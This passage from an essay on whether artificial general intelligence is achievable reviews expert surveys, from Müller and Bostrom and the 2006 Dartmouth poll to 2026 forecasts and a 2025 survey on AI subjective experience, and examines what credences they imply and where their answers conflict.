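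A credence of 0.03 to 0.20 in the catch-all hypothesis therefore seems reasonable, and 0.50 seems hard to justify without specific reasons to distrust the other hypotheses. The chance of AGI under the catch-all is probably above 0.1, because an unknown truth would rule out AGI only if it blocked every route, including those that don't imitate the brain.

### What experts say

Surveys show how these figures compare with expert opinion. Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. They asked people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and to give the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. People could answer "never" for any of the three probabilities.

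Only 1.2 per cent of respondents ticked "never" for the 10 per cent mark, 4.1 per cent for the 50 per cent mark and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent mark. Taken literally, the last figure means that about five in six had a credence of at least 0.9 that such a machine would exist eventually. Someone with the illustrative credence of 0.96 would be in that majority, while someone at 0.88 would be just outside it.

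But 72 of the 170 respondents had attended conferences on AGI, so they were not a cross-section of experts. Their answers were also hard to reconcile with each other. In reply to another question, 17.8 per cent said that no method would ever contribute to building such a machine. Anyone who believed this should also have ticked "never" for the 10 per cent mark, but only two people did.

An earlier poll gave a very different result. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 per cent of 123 participants said machines would never simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The wording may explain part of the difference, because "every other aspect" could include consciousness.

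Of the 89 Dartmouth participants who answered a question about the brain's basic operations, 19 said that people would never understand them well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. On a separate question, 15 of 110 said the same about the brain's architecture. Fifty people had said that machines would never match human intelligence, so most of them can't have been relying on permanent ignorance of the brain's basic operations, unless many of them skipped the question about them.

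More recent forecasts are mostly about dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave about the same probability.

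The survey's best-known results are the median dates, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100. The experts' figures include a 20 per cent chance that it won't, so they imply a probability of roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, by 2050. Their overall probability reaches 50 per cent only in about 2057.

The remaining 20 per cent includes the chance that AGI is impossible, but also the chance that it arrives after 2100, costs too much or leaves the panel divided, or that people stop trying to build it. So the median expert's credence that people can ever build AGI should be at least 0.8 and is probably much higher. Unlike the illustrative figures, the 2026 forecasts take current AI systems into account, so they don't show what the same experts would conclude from evidence about brains alone.

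Expert forecasts have other weaknesses. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that every group has moved its predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. Under the rule about future evidence, forecasters who expect to keep moving their dates earlier should move them now.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The survey asked about AI systems with subjective experience, such as seeing colours or feeling pain, which is close to strong AI in Searle's sense. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that no such system will ever exist, and the median member of the public gave 25 per cent. The averages were higher, at 29 and 37 per cent, because a minority in each group thought such systems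 will very likely never exist.

The median researcher thought it 70 per cent likely that such systems will exist by 2100. But when Dreksler and colleagues asked how likely it was that people would be able to tell, the median answer in both groups was 60 per cent.
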